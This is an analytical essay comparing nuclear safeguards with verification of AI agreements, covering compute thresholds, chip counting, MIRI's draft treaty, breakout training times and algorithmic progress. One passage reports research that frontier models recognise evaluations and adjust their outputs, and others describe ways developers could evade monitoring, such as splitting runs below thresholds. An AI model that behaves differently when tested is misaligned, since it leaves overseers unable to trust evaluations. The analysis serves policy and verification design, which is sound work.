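If inspectors return, they cannot resume where they stopped. The IAEA said in November 2025 that it had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on earlier measurements, according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Inspectors would have to find and measure the stock again, partly at bombed sites. If some of it were missing, they might be unable to tell whether the bombing had buried or scattered it or Iran had moved it. A shortfall of less than a tenth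 of the stock could amount to one SQ, which is about 42 kg of uranium at 60 percent.

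## What could be counted in AI as safeguards count nuclear material

The argument for using nuclear safeguards as a model for AI agreements rests on five premises:

1. Nobody can build the prohibited AI without something that inspectors can count.
2. Getting from the warning threshold to the red line takes an appreciable time.
3. Negotiators can estimate that time, and it stays stable for long enough to base a rule on it.
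4. Inspectors can detect a violation in less than that time.
5. Somebody can and will act in the time that is left.

A warning system needs all five premises to hold, and for AI even the first is in dispute. In North Korea, the IAEA reported the broken seals almost immediately, but nobody stopped the reprocessing, so only the last premise failed.

The significant quantity (SQ) is useful because of how nuclear material behaves. Inspectors can weigh plutonium before anyone has made a weapon from it. Nobody can copy it, so a state that diverts some has less left to show the inspectors. Every nuclear weapon also needs direct-use material, so a state without any cannot build one. The main candidates for an AI equivalent compare as follows:

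| Candidate | Measurable before the prohibited model exists? | Can anyone copy it? | How closely does it track danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Yes, from the plan for the training run | No, but the resulting model can be copied | Roughly, and the relationship changes every year |
| Chips | Yes | No | Loosely, because most chips do harmless work |
| Model weights | Only in unfinished versions | Yes, at almost no cost | Closely, but nobody can read the danger from the numbers |
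| Measured capability | Only in weaker or unfinished models | Yes, along with the weights | Most directly, if the tests are reliable |

Training computation resembles the work of enriching uranium, chips resemble the centrifuges, and weights resemble the enriched product. The comparison is least accurate for weights, because they can be copied, unlike a weapon's worth of enriched uranium.

### Training computation

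A developer has to reserve chips for a training run, so it decides roughly how large the run will be before starting. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 70 billion weights and 2.4 trillion tokens of data needs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations (FLOP). An inspector who knows the planned number of weights and tokens can check the developer's estimate in advance.

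The inspector also has to know what the estimate includes. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from a George Washington University law journal, there is no agreed standard for measuring training computation. Most estimates include only the final pre-training run, not earlier test runs or later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act includes all computation used to improve the model before release, such as generating artificial training data. Two inspectors could therefore reach different FLOP totals for the same model, just as two accountants could disagree about a plant's plutonium if only one of them counted the scrap.

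A model's average prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training computation increases, but its abilities are less predictable. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had almost no success at arithmetic, but performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. The law article replies that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. That seems right for a red line in an agreement, which would depend on whether a model can complete a dangerous task.

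Better training methods also keep reducing the computation needed for a given result. For language models, the law article cites an estimate that improved algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. At that rate, the computation needed for a given capability falls to an eighth in 27 months, and an AI threshold would have to fall with it. Cochran wanted to reduce the SQ for plutonium by the same factor to reflect decades of progress.

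*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using training computation as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating the threshold. A warning threshold has roughly the same function. The case for defining the red line itself by training computation is weaker, because a prohibition based on a poor proxy will ban some harmless models and permit some dangerous ones.

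### Chips

Inspectors could count chips much as the IAEA counts fuel assemblies. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how this might work:

1. Every advanced AI chip has a unique identifier, and states report where each chip is.
2. Inspectors choose identifiers at random and ask the data centre to show them those chips.
3. They also count the chips in the server rooms and search other rooms for undeclared ones.
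4. At the factories, instruments on the chip-making machines reveal whether the owner is under-reporting production.

Few factories make such chips, so their supply chain should be easier to monitor than that of uranium, which Baker considers relatively decentralised.

A chip is either present or missing, so the IAEA's sampling formula applies directly. If a data centre declares 100,000 chips, inspectors need to check about 230 to have a 90 percent chance of noticing that 1,000 are missing. For the same chance of noticing that 16 are missing, they need to check about 13,400. The workload therefore depends heavily on how small a diversion inspectors need to detect.

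A significant number of chips is hard to define because the number a developer needs depends on how long it is willing to wait. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, is enough for concern however long a state keeps it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared and monitored facility. They estimate that 16 H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. A chip limit therefore implies an assumption about how long a secret run could go undetected.

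Chips also differ in speed and memory, and owners can connect them over a network. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion half-precision operations per second and set a separate limit on total memory. They treat chips as a single cluster if the chips are in the same place, work on the same task, or have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second. Without a rule like this, an owner could count one large cluster as several small ones.

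The main weakness of counting chips is that the count does not show how they are used. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one week and to train a prohibited model the next. Baker acknowledges that nuclear verification offers no obvious precedent for checking how a computer is used, and suggests chips with built-in features such as a tamper-evident log of their activity. Enrichment plants raise a similar problem because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapon material, but inspectors can sample the product.

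### Model weights and measured capability

Nuclear material accounting would not detect the copying of a model's weights, though weights may seem the natural thing to safeguard because anyone who has them and enough chips to run them has the model. The accounting assumes that material is conserved, so whatever leaves a plant is missing from the closing stock. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the material unaccounted for would be zero even if someone had stolen a copy of every model in the building.

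Counting a model's weights does not help either, because a developer normally fixes their number before training starts. An untrained model is therefore as large as the finished one, although it can do nothing useful. Inspectors might still ask for copies of the weights at intervals during training and test what the unfinished model can do.

An agreement would ideally limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do, and a model cannot be tested until it exists. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), tests can show that a model has a particular capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A model may fail because the testers asked in the wrong way or because it behaves differently under test. The paper cites research in which frontier models recognised evaluations with up to 80 percent accuracy, and reports that such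 models adjust their outputs when they recognise one.

A nuclear inspector is in a better position, because plutonium weighs the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. The state may hide some of it, but the inspector can measure whatever they find. An AI model may be more capable than its test results suggest, even when its developer has fully declared it.

### A buffer zone in FLOP: the MIRI proposal

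Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence until it can be done safely. Their draft agreement defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot wait for a model to demonstrate that ability, so the draft sets limits on training computation:

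| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| Training run from 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training run above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |

The warning threshold is 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and the red line is 10<sup>24</sup>, so the buffer zone between them covers a hundredfold increase in computation. Before starting a run in this zone, the developer has to report its training code, its data and the expected FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China have to approve the run in writing and check that it uses only techniques from an approved list. During the run, an international technical body can ask for intermediate versions of the model and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities. It can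 also grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The Acheson-Lilienthal report would have treated nationally owned uranium mines similarly. Under such a rule, inspectors do not have to prove intent, which would be nearly impossible for a general-purpose technology.

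MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives reasons for the numbers, chiefly that nobody knows how much computation would produce a superintelligence or an AI that could automate AI research. Formulas known as scaling laws predict how a model's error falls as computation increases, but not what the model will be able to do, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible choice is to brake.

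The red line is therefore below what developers had already reached in 2025. Two capable models whose weights anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a limit below existing levels, since it required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Their draft is more lenient in that it would let people keep using existing models.

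The limit would also become less severe as training grew more efficient. MIRI expected an agreement to take effect one to two years after its proposal, and cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. By then, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would achieve what had taken 3 to 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at the time of the proposal. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both fall within that range, so the limit might permit models about as good as these.

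MIRI chose the lower threshold mainly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and because models trained with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP had so far seemed harmless. The separate limit on post-training addresses models whose weights are already public. Governments cannot prevent people from using these models, but Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications. This limit has to be lower because post-training starts from a finished model, which may already have been trained with far more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

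MIRI has considerable doubts about its own thresholds. It calls them a "gamble" that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is not enough for superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts. It suspects that efficiency is improving faster than threefold a year, and it admits that inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. This monitoring problem particularly affects the post-training limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, because an undeclared cluster of 16 chips would reach it in about ten weeks at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

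The limits also apply to individual runs, which raises the problem of protracted diversion. A developer could post-train a model twenty times with 9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP each time. Every run would be below the level at which monitoring starts, but the total of 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would exceed the post-training limit. Negotiators could close the gap by counting a model's total training compute, as the EU's AI Act does for training before release. Inspectors would then need each model's training history, not just a record of large runs.

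Dangerous capabilities would also move down through the buffer zone as they came to require less computation. If the requirement fell threefold each year, after about 4.2 years a run at the warning threshold could achieve what initially took a run at the red line. The draft tries to prevent this by banning research that makes frontier AI more capable. The list of approved techniques helps to enforce the ban, because an unfamiliar method in a monitored run would be evidence of forbidden research. Without an effective research ban, a fixed FLOP threshold could hardly last for the decades that MIRI thinks a halt may need.

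The thresholds can change, however. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change them immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree for the change to last. Politics has helped keep the IAEA's SQs unchanged. An AI agreement that needed two rivals to consent to every lasting correction might have the same problem, with much less time to solve it.

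### Yellow lines and red lines

A buffer zone can also be based on capability tests. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed a "yellow line" as an early warning below the red line. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while those above it would need stricter safety measures. According to the paper, scientists would first have to agree on where the lines should be.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, adopted the idea in their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It has three zones:

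- In the green zone, developers may deploy a model normally and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, a model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment.
- In the red zone, developers should suspend the model's development, its deployment or both.

The tests cover seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and fraud by several AI systems acting together. In the first round, in 2025, every model was in the green or yellow zone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February 2026 for version 1.5, the current version of the framework.

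Setting separate lines for separate dangers, as the IAEA sets separate SQs for different materials, is an advantage over a single FLOP limit. A capability test can also catch a small, efficient model that MIRI's thresholds would miss. But it cannot be used to stop a large training run until the run has produced something to test, and a model might go from green to red between two rounds of testing.

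One remedy is to set the warning threshold according to how often the tests take place. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), includes an "alert threshold" meant to show when a model might reach a critical capability before the next evaluation. As a formula, this means

alert threshold = red line − (fastest expected gain per month × months between tests)

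Suppose the red line is a score of 80, models gain at most five points a month, and developers test them every three months. The alert threshold should be no higher than 65. If governments need two more months to respond, the limit drops to 55. The IAEA takes the conversion time as given and adjusts the interval between inspections, but an AI developer can also adjust the threshold. The method depends on a good estimate of the fastest possible gain, and it would fail if a capability jumped suddenly, as arithmetic did with GPT-3.

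Test-based measures can change quickly. In August 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the indices on its risk-monitoring platform had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a "key threshold". Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform the month before, so some of the rise might come from changes in the measurement. A treaty body would have to separate changes in the models from changes in the measurement before it could accuse anyone of approaching a red line. The IAEA has far less trouble with this because it measures nuclear material in kilograms, which stay the same when the agency changes its instruments.

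### The objection that AI has nothing to weigh

Critics of the nuclear analogy think the search for an AI significant quantity is misguided. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the British think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that nuclear safeguards depend on physical bottlenecks. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without special materials, and these are so distinctive that inspectors can discover secret work from tiny traces. AI is general-purpose software, and the spread of open-source models makes it even harder to contain. They conclude that verification like the IAEA's would not work for AI, and recommend looking to bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews products before they reach the market.

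Rost's narrower objection is that testing an AI's capabilities may require evaluators who understand the task at least as well as the AI does, whereas IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the scientists they are checking. An "IAEA for AI" that ignored this difference would copy the agency's institutions without the measurements that make its findings credible.

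Baker's work offers a reply to Afina and Lewis. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and training the most advanced models takes very large numbers of them. Afina and Lewis themselves note that training can require supercomputers. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, most foreseeable problems in verifying limits on such training would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has overcome. The preparation includes developing ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets. Baker concedes that AI has no obvious equivalent of the particles that reveal secret enrichment, a gap that matters most for finding hidden data centres.

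The reply works for large training runs but not for weights that are already public, which Afina and Lewis rightly say can hardly be contained. It also doesn't answer Rost's objection, because inspectors with a perfect inventory of chips still wouldn't know what a model can do.

It also depends on how developers build AI today. A nuclear weapon will always need nuclear material, but no law of physics requires a dangerous AI to use thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues warn that if efficiency keeps improving at its past rate, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be enough, and that a different approach to AI might need far less computation. The first premise holds for frontier training with current methods but could become false.

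An agreement could prepare for this by using capability tests to correct its FLOP thresholds. Scher and colleagues propose that the technical body evaluate models trained in the buffer zone and adjust the limits if those models are more capable than expected. For instance, if models trained with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP began to pass tests that had once required 10<sup>23</sup>, the technical body would have grounds to lower both thresholds tenfold. To keep secret training equally slow, it would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100-equivalents to one or two, which would mean inspectors had to look for single machines.

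## Time to train a prohibited model from scratch

The easiest part of the AI conversion time to estimate is the training run itself. For a developer that starts from scratch,

training time = FLOP required ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used)

Like the breakout formula for enrichment, this calculation divides the remaining work by the capacity. An H100 chip can perform about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second at half precision, the number format used to define the H100-equivalent, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) assume that a long training run uses 40 percent of peak capacity.

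At that rate, 1,000 chips together perform about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. They need 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the red line in MIRI's draft agreement. Other cases follow by multiplying or dividing:

| H100 chips | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
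| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 292 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

The last column is closer to current practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs had probably exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the time the report appeared.

The seven-hour figure is a lower limit. A developer adjusts a model's weights in many successive steps, and a fairly small model does not provide enough work in each step to keep 100,000 chips busy. The run would therefore take longer, though probably still days rather than months.

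MIRI estimates that 16 chips, the largest cluster its draft leaves unmonitored, would take 730 days to train a prohibited model, assuming they constantly run at full speed. At 40 percent of full speed, they would take five years. But H100s work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer who used 8-bit numbers and ran the chips at half their capacity would also finish in about two years. Scher and colleagues use these settings to estimate the cost of training. Two years is therefore a sensible cautious estimate, even though few developers would achieve it.

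### How accurate is the formula?

The number format and the share of capacity used can change the result severalfold. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) assumes 8-bit numbers and 55 percent use, which would shorten the 29-day run to between ten and eleven days. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that training an Italian model used only 21 percent of the chips' capacity in the main phase and 8 to 14 percent in two later ones. At 21 percent, the 29-day run would take 56 days.

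The larger version of the Swiss language model Apertus took 6.74 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and *Apertus* (2025) estimates that the run would realistically take about 90 days on 4,096 chips of roughly the H100's speed. For the same run, the formula gives 48 days, assuming the chips use 40 percent of their capacity. This is too short by almost half because the 90 days include overheads and the chips used less of their capacity than the formula assumes.

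An inspectorate should plan for the shorter times. A developer racing to finish before anyone notices would have good reason to use its chips efficiently, so an estimate based on the average run would overstate how much time inspectors have. Still, a roughly fivefold uncertainty is only slightly worse than the fourfold range the IAEA accepts for low-enriched uranium.

### Little warning once the chips are running

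MIRI's buffer zone covers a hundredfold increase in computation, from 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A developer with 1,000 chips would need about a month to cross it, and one with 10,000 chips would need about three days. A developer could also start a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run directly, without stopping at the warning threshold. With 1,000 chips, that run would pass 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP after seven hours.

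Monthly inspections would be nearly useless for catching a developer who trains a prohibited model from scratch. With 10,000 chips, the developer could start the run the day after one visit and finish more than three weeks before the next. Inspectors would need to monitor the chips continuously.

Negotiators could instead choose a minimum training time and work backwards to a limit on hardware, as American officials did with Iran's centrifuges. If a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP must take at least 90 days at 40 percent use, nobody may have a cluster of more than about 325 H100-equivalents. A minimum of one year would lower the limit to about 80. Either limit would force the owners of every large AI data centre in the world to close it or split it into small, disconnected parts.

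Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that existing chips make breakout time too short. They note that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that supply them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They still prefer to monitor the chips so that people can keep using today's AI, and are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough. Their choice has economic advantages, but it gives up almost all the warning time that a lack of chips would provide.

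### Obtaining chips and building the data centre

A developer without chips needs much longer. It has to buy them, find a site with enough electricity, and install power and cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how AI companies once only had to rent small amounts of computing capacity, but by the 2020s needed tens of thousands of chips, which took a long time to negotiate for and receive.

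Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses construction times to decide how much notice a state should give before leaving an AI agreement. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is starting to build the facilities. Members need enough time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt site was 12 months. Finke recommends four months' notice, slightly more than the three months in the NPT. The estimate leaves out the time needed to get the chips.

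The four-month record appears to be that of Colossus, a data centre that the AI company xAI reportedly built in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The 12-month plan was for its successor, Colossus 2, and newer figures show how that went. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives these dates, based on satellite images and company documents:

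| Date | Time since land clearing began | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | – | None |
| 19 October 2025 | Under 8 months | 278,000 H100-equivalents |
| 6 April 2026 | 13 months | 556,000 H100-equivalents |
| 15 June 2026 | 15½ months | 1,112,000 H100-equivalents |

Colossus 2 probably passed one gigawatt of total power between April and June 2026, a few months later than planned. xAI had a head start because it began next to an existing building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt, so Colossus 2 is still near the fast end. These dates are approximate, since Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished when it lacks better evidence.

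For early warning, the date when a data center's first chips become usable matters more than the date when it is completed. In October 2025, with a quarter of its June 2026 capacity, Colossus 2 could have performed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about ten and a half days at 40 percent use. At its June 2026 size, it would need less than three days. xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, which takes almost five months by the formula. The full Colossus 2 could do the same work in 13 days.

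Construction time gives much less protection against a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because 1,000 chips do not need a special site. Berg and Ho assume that a server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts. A thousand chips would therefore fill 125 servers and draw about 1.3 megawatts, which many existing data centres could supply. A hundred thousand chips would draw almost 130 megawatts.

A lower red line keeps developers further from dangerous capabilities but gives inspectors less to see. MIRI recognises this disadvantage, noting that 100,000 chips and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips and a run of 10<sup>24</sup>. Both runs take 29 days, but the larger one normally requires months of visible construction first.

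The IAEA assumes in its conversion times that a state's plants already exist. The equivalent for AI would be to assume that the chips are installed and running, and to count only the training time. For many actors this assumption is true. In November 2026, three American sites had more than 800 megawatts of power for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Negotiators could add months of construction time only for countries where they were confident that inspectors had found all the chips.

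### How better algorithms erode a fixed threshold

The formula also includes the FLOP required for training, which keeps falling as algorithms and data improve. Training time falls in proportion, and if the agreement's limit stays fixed, a model that was once far over it can become legal to train.

The usual estimate is that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. It comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which covered only pre-training, in models from 2012 to 2023. More recent estimates vary widely, but most are higher.

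MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines models released from 2023 to 2025, including their post-training. For each of several capability levels, it identifies the models that reached that level with less computation than any before them, and fits a line to estimate how fast the required computation fell. The median decline is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. For the following year, MIRI expected a decline of about 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance of it being between 2-fold and 200-fold.

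*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single capability score. Within families of models that share the same algorithms and data, the score rises by an average of 0.168 each time the training computation grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Frontier models, however, improved by a further 0.297 a year that extra computation does not explain. To get the same improvement from computation alone, a developer would have had to multiply it by

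e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 6

so the requirement fell about sixfold a year. The estimate relies on only three families of Meta's Llama models. One of them suggests a fourfold fall and another a twentyfold one, and the full range of uncertainty is from 1 to 50.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds an improvement of only about 1.6-fold if data and model size stay the same.

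The choice between these estimates matters a lot within two years. Suppose a prohibited model initially takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, ten times MIRI's red line. With 1,000 H100s at 40 percent use, that is 292 days of training. Two years later, the requirement would be as follows:

| Fall per year | Source of the estimate | FLOP needed after two years | Training time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
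| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 3.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 114 days |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 32 days |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 8 days |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.9 days |
| 20-fold | MIRI | 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 18 hours |

If the computation needed to train the model falls threefold each year, it is still just above the red line after two years. If it falls tenfold each year, it is only a tenth of the permitted amount by then, and a developer could reach the prohibited capability after one year without exceeding the red line in FLOP. Training the model on a cluster of 16 chips would take 50 years at the start, but after two years at the tenfold rate it would take six months. The buffer between MIRI's two thresholds would also last only two years at that rate, half as long as at the threefold rate.

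Chips are also improving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year. This lets a developer with a fixed budget finish training sooner, although the FLOP needed stays the same.

### Would progress continue under a limit?

All these rates come from years in which developers were free to train ever larger models, and progress may be slower under an agreement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes that two changes could account for most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023: the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more as training runs grow. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup>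 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore have come from using the same few ideas at a larger scale.

If so, a cap on training runs would also limit what new algorithms could achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of this view, in which capabilities would eventually stop improving if developers stopped adding computation. But the same appendix suggests that developers under a long-term limit might learn to make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

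The evidence for dependence on scale is also fairly thin. The experiments used at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so the conclusions about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP runs are extrapolated over five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI adds that capabilities had improved over the previous year with little growth in training computation, and attributes this improvement mainly to better data. A limit on FLOP would not stop developers from improving their data.

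The highest estimates, 20-fold and 60-fold, may also be too high for the first violation, because they measure how quickly developers catch up with capabilities that somebody has already reached. Catching up is easier, partly because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the computation. Nobody could build the first model beyond the red line this way, because there would be no such model to learn from. The estimates might be about right for the second violation.

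Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the threefold rate. If an inspectorate lowered its thresholds on a steady schedule, one such advance could leave them two years out of date.

Progress might even accelerate if AI systems did more of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could speed itself up without additional chips or people. This happens in 49 percent of the simulations, a figure Tadepalli warns is not a probability. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than everything else in the model combined. Tadepalli's central estimate is a modest 2.5-fold a year, but it mainly concerns the computation needed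 to run an AI model, not to train one.

For planning, tenfold a year seems a better assumption than threefold. It is close to the middle of the recent estimates that include post-training, and a threshold set too low is easier to correct than one set so high that somebody legally trains a prohibited model. At that rate, negotiators would have to lower the thresholds at least once a year or slow progress itself. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks that governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to restrain development for more than a few months.

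### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers one successful run, but developers rarely succeed on the first attempt. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the chip-hours used for a released model and states that the total excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and experiments with alternative designs. The reported total for Apertus also excludes failures and downtime.

Large runs also need preparation that more chips cannot always speed up. Developers first train a series of smaller models to predict how a large one will behave, and then do trial runs to find faults. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and much more human effort to train than expected. A developer attempting a run far larger than any it had done before would probably spend weeks or months on this preparation.

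A government starting a secret project would also need to collect or buy data and recruit staff who know how to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Barnett thinks other governments might therefore notice if top researchers disappeared into a secret programme.

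Because of these omissions, the real time from decision to finished model is usually longer than the formula's estimate. But adding the omitted work to the AI conversion time would be risky, because a developer can do most of it before breaking any rule. It can collect data, hire staff and test its software while training only permitted models. The experiments on the transformer's efficiency are an extreme case, since a single H100 could run the largest of them in about 42 minutes.

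An agreement can recover some of this time by prohibiting part of the preparation. Suppose a developer needs three months of experiments before a 29-day training run. If only the run is prohibited, inspectors have 29 days to detect a violation. If the experiments are prohibited too, inspectors have about four months, provided they can tell prohibited experiments from permitted ones.

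## Time to upgrade an existing model past the red line

A developer that already has a model at the warning threshold can upgrade it past the red line instead of training a new one, much as a state with plutonium metal can skip reprocessing. No simple formula predicts how long this takes, so estimates have to start from measured upgrades.

The developer can give the model better tools and instructions, let it compute for longer on each task, or train it further. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, measured such improvements by the extra training computation needed for the same gain. Most of the improvements they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. MIRI's buffer zone covers a hundredfold increase, so two tenfold improvements would cross it if their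 effects multiplied, but often they won't because both may fix the same mistakes.

### Better tools and prompting

Developers turn a language model into an agent by adding a scaffold, software that lets the model run programs, read files and react to the results. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite its own scaffold while the model's weights stayed the same. The agent went from solving 20 percent of problems to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The improved scaffold also helped when they switched to other models, so a developer might improve a scaffold using a permitted model, then use it with a more capable one.

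The agent started with a very simple scaffold, which left a lot of room for improvement. A developer has less to gain if inspectors test the model with a good scaffold. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, chooses and adjusts a scaffold on a small set of practice tasks before the main test. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. A developer could therefore improve its scaffold in about the time inspectors need to test the model with the old one.

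### More computation at use

A model can answer immediately, or it can reason at length, make several attempts and choose the best. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested how much a larger token limit helps models attack simulated computer networks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved results by up to 59 percent and required no special skill from the operator. Each tenfold increase in tokens improved results by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

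Using more computation on each task requires no preparation, so the conversion time is zero. But with a fixed number of chips, a developer that uses ten times as much computation on each task can do only a tenth as many tasks. This limit may not matter if the red line concerns something a model needs to do only once.

Inspectors therefore have to test a model with as much computation as a determined developer could afford, or estimate what it would do with that much. The steady gains the institute found suggest that inspectors could make this estimate by testing at one, ten and a hundred million tokens and extrapolating from the results, though extrapolating too far would be guesswork.

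### Further training

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the measured upgrade that used the least compute. The researchers trained an existing model with 32 billion weights on just 1,000 problems with worked solutions. The model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition before the training and 15 afterwards, or 17 when it was made to reason for longer. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, that is about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of the draft's lower threshold.

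The worked solutions came from a stronger model, however, so this method helps only with catching up.

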